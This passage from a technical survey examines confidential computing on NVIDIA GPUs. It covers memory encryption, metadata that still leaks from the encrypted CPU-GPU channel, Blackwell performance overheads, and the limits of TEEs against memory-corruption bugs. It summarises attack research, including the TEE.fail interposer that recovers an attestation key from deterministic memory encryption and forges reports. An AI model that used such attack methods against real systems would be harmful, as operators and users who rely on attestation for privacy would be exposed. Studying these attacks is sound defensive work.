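Researchers disagree about whether the GPU also encrypts its own memory. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, list memory encryption as a feature of the H100, though they say the details are unclear. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves this memory unprotected and that its Blackwell successor, the B100, encrypts it. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that even Blackwell protects its memory only with access control. They found that a Blackwell B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed.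 This fits their account but does not prove it, because hardware might encrypt data without a noticeable delay.

The answer matters mainly if an attacker can physically tap the memory. That may be easier on the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card that also supports confidential computing but has its memory chips outside the GPU package.

### What the encrypted channel still reveals

Gu and colleagues looked for weaknesses on each path between the VM and the GPU. They found that the contents of commands were encrypted, but some of the surrounding information was not:

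| Traffic | What a hostile host can see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | It can see when commands run, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop them |
| Copies through that processor | It may be able to infer their size from how long they take |
| Set-up of Unified Memory | It can change queue pointers, but signatures should stop altered commands |
| Erasing of freed memory | It can read the commands and change the signals that report completion |

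None of this gave the researchers a user's data or model. The last weakness could matter if a false signal made the driver reuse memory before the GPU had erased it, but they did not demonstrate such an attack. They could not check how CUDA protects ordinary data and GPU kernels because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### Blackwell and the new PCIe standards

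Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. NVIDIA left this traffic unencrypted on Hopper for speed, even in the mode that gives a confidential VM several GPUs, but encrypts it on Blackwell.

A server with eight B300s can also be shared between confidential tenants, with one, two, four or eight GPUs each. Yin and Wang ran two tenants at once, and each could see only its own two GPUs. But attestation covers the GPUs and not the network between them, because host software configures the switches and a tenant can't verify that software or its routing rules.

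Three standards could eventually replace the shared buffer. SPDM, which NVIDIA already uses, authenticates a device and sets up keys. IDE encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware, and TDISP controls how a VM accepts a device as trusted. The GPU could then read the VM's private memory directly, with the IOMMU restricting its access. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's release notes for driver 590 show that Hopper and Blackwell still relied on the shared buffer.

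Direct access would be faster, but it could give a hijacked GPU kernel a shorter route to the VM's memory. GHost-Attack shows the risk of letting a GPU reach more of the host process than the program meant to share. If the VM lets the GPU read all its memory, the new standards will not stop a hijacked kernel from reading it, because they treat the GPU as trusted.

### What it costs to run AI models

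Two studies from 2026 measured Blackwell GPUs with and without confidential computing:

| Study | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Well-configured inference on four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Well-configured inference on eight B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference with standard, unadapted software | 30% to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10% to 13% |
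| Yin and Wang | A B300 serving requests at a limited rate | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | A B300 generating text with a 27-billion-parameter model | 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | A B300 running a mixture-of-experts model, which uses part of its network for each word | 27.6% |

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's calculations. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) showed with a small test program. The program launched 181 GPU kernels to imitate one step of text generation, and the step took 2.4 times as long with confidential computing on. Launching one kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, so the launches added 181 × 12.25 = 2,217 microseconds, or about 60% of the total increase.

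When the program recorded all the launches in advance as an NVIDIA CUDA graph and submitted them together, the slowdown fell to 4%. CUDA graphs do not help with the traffic between GPUs, which accounts for the slowdown in training.

Copying data in the background also loses its advantage, because the encrypted copies have to wait for each other. On a B300, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed on one model by changing one scheduling option in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by sending its weights through several channels at once.

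Faster GPUs can increase the relative slowdown because they speed up the calculations but not the encrypted data transfers. The same workload lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on a B300. For the older H100, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites a slowdown of 4% to 8% under specific conditions.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which develops software for running programs in confidential VMs. Both companies have an interest in showing that the slowdown is manageable. Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs, so small differences between those figures mean little. The same GPU can lose 1% of its speed on one workload and more than a quarter on another, so operators should measure their own workloads.

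### Forging the evidence

Attestation is useful only if nobody can forge the signed reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption on the CPU side. They placed a circuit board between a server's memory module and its socket and recorded the encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

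Intel's server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt it directly, but can recognise it when it appears again. When Intel's attestation software signs a report, its secret key determines which values it looks up in a small table. By matching ciphertexts to table entries, the researchers recovered the key from a single signing operation.

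With that key, they could sign a report stating that any computer was a genuine TDX machine. They also obtained a valid NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications built on Phala's software then passed the checks while running without TEE protection. Users of such a service would believe their prompts were private, but the operator could read them all.

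The attack worked without extracting a key from the GPU because the checks did not establish that the CPU and GPU were in the same machine. Intel's guide to its attestation service describes collecting independent evidence from each. A report that tied the GPU to a particular VM would block the borrowed attestation, but only if the attacker did not have the CPU key.

An attacker needs physical access to a suitable server, but can use their own. The attack is therefore most dangerous on open networks, where anyone can offer a computer and the attestation is the only reason to trust it. To attack a large cloud company's customers, the attacker would probably need an insider to tamper with a server or send work to a compromised one.

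Intel (2025) and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both say their products are not meant to protect against such physical attacks, and AMD plans no fix. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the encryption on existing CPUs. Some services now check that a server is in a known data centre or accept only CPUs on an approved list. These checks help, but users again have to trust whoever controls the data centre.

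### What the makers leave out

NVIDIA's protection inherits the weaknesses of the confidential VM, because the VM holds the data before the GPU does and controls the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs. They also report that NVIDIA's threat model does not cover a host that refuses to run the work, or an attacker who opens the GPU package to probe its memory.

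Another gap is side channels, which Graviton, HIX and Ascend-CC all exclude, although Telekine's timing experiment shows they can reveal information about encrypted input. Language models generate text one token at a time, in a regular pattern of memory accesses. *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that nobody has systematically studied what these patterns reveal inside a TEE.

### Does a TEE make up for missing canaries or ASLR?

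Trusted execution does not stop memory-corruption attacks, because hostile input arrives through the same protected channel as any other request. If Guo and colleagues' image server were moved into a confidential VM with an H100, an attacker with an ordinary account could still send an oversized image over an encrypted connection. The VM would decrypt the image, encrypt it again for the GPU and put it in the shared buffer. The GPU would correctly verify that nobody had changed the image on the way. The faulty GPU kernel would then copy too much of it into a small array and overwrite a return address.

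The array and the return address are both in protected GPU memory, so the firewall does not block an overflow from one to the other. Attestation does not help either. The GPU's report covers its firmware and driver, and the VM's report covers the software loaded at launch. Both reports can be accurate when a genuine program has a bug, and neither changes if the attacker later injects code. Ascend-CC's check of each task has the same limit, because a faulty function passes if the model's owner supplied it.

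Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude bugs in the user's own enclave and GPU code from HIX's goals. Gu and colleagues mention the code injection attack by Guo and colleagues, but say that such attacks typically require direct access to the GPU and become critical if an attacker breaks into the VM. That understates the risk to a public service, because the attack on the image server needed only a suitable bug and a request from a remote user.

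A TEE restricts what a hijacked GPU kernel can do. Once an H100's computing units have used protected memory, the hardware stops them from accessing unprotected memory, so the kernel cannot copy secrets directly to memory the host can read. But the kernel can still corrupt a neural network's weights, or put another user's data into a reply that the server then encrypts and sends to the attacker as usual.

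This is a particular problem when parties sharing a TEE do not trust each other. Ascend-CC is meant to let one company supply a secret model and another supply secret data. If the model's code has a memory bug, the data owner might be able to read the weights by sending malformed input.

Honeycomb, by Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), comes closer to dealing with memory errors. It is a software TEE for AMD GPUs that analyses each program's GPU code before running it, to confirm that the code cannot reach another program's memory. An overflow that stays within a program's own memory could still overwrite that program's data.

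Some other defences become harder to use inside a TEE. NVIDIA turns off performance counters and detailed profiling in confidential mode, so a counter-based monitor such as ShadowScope would have no data.

Canaries should still work, since they are ordinary instructions in the compiled GPU kernel. A TEE could also let customers confirm that the service is running a version with canaries switched on, if the VM's attestation report covers the compiled program and the developer publishes how to build it.
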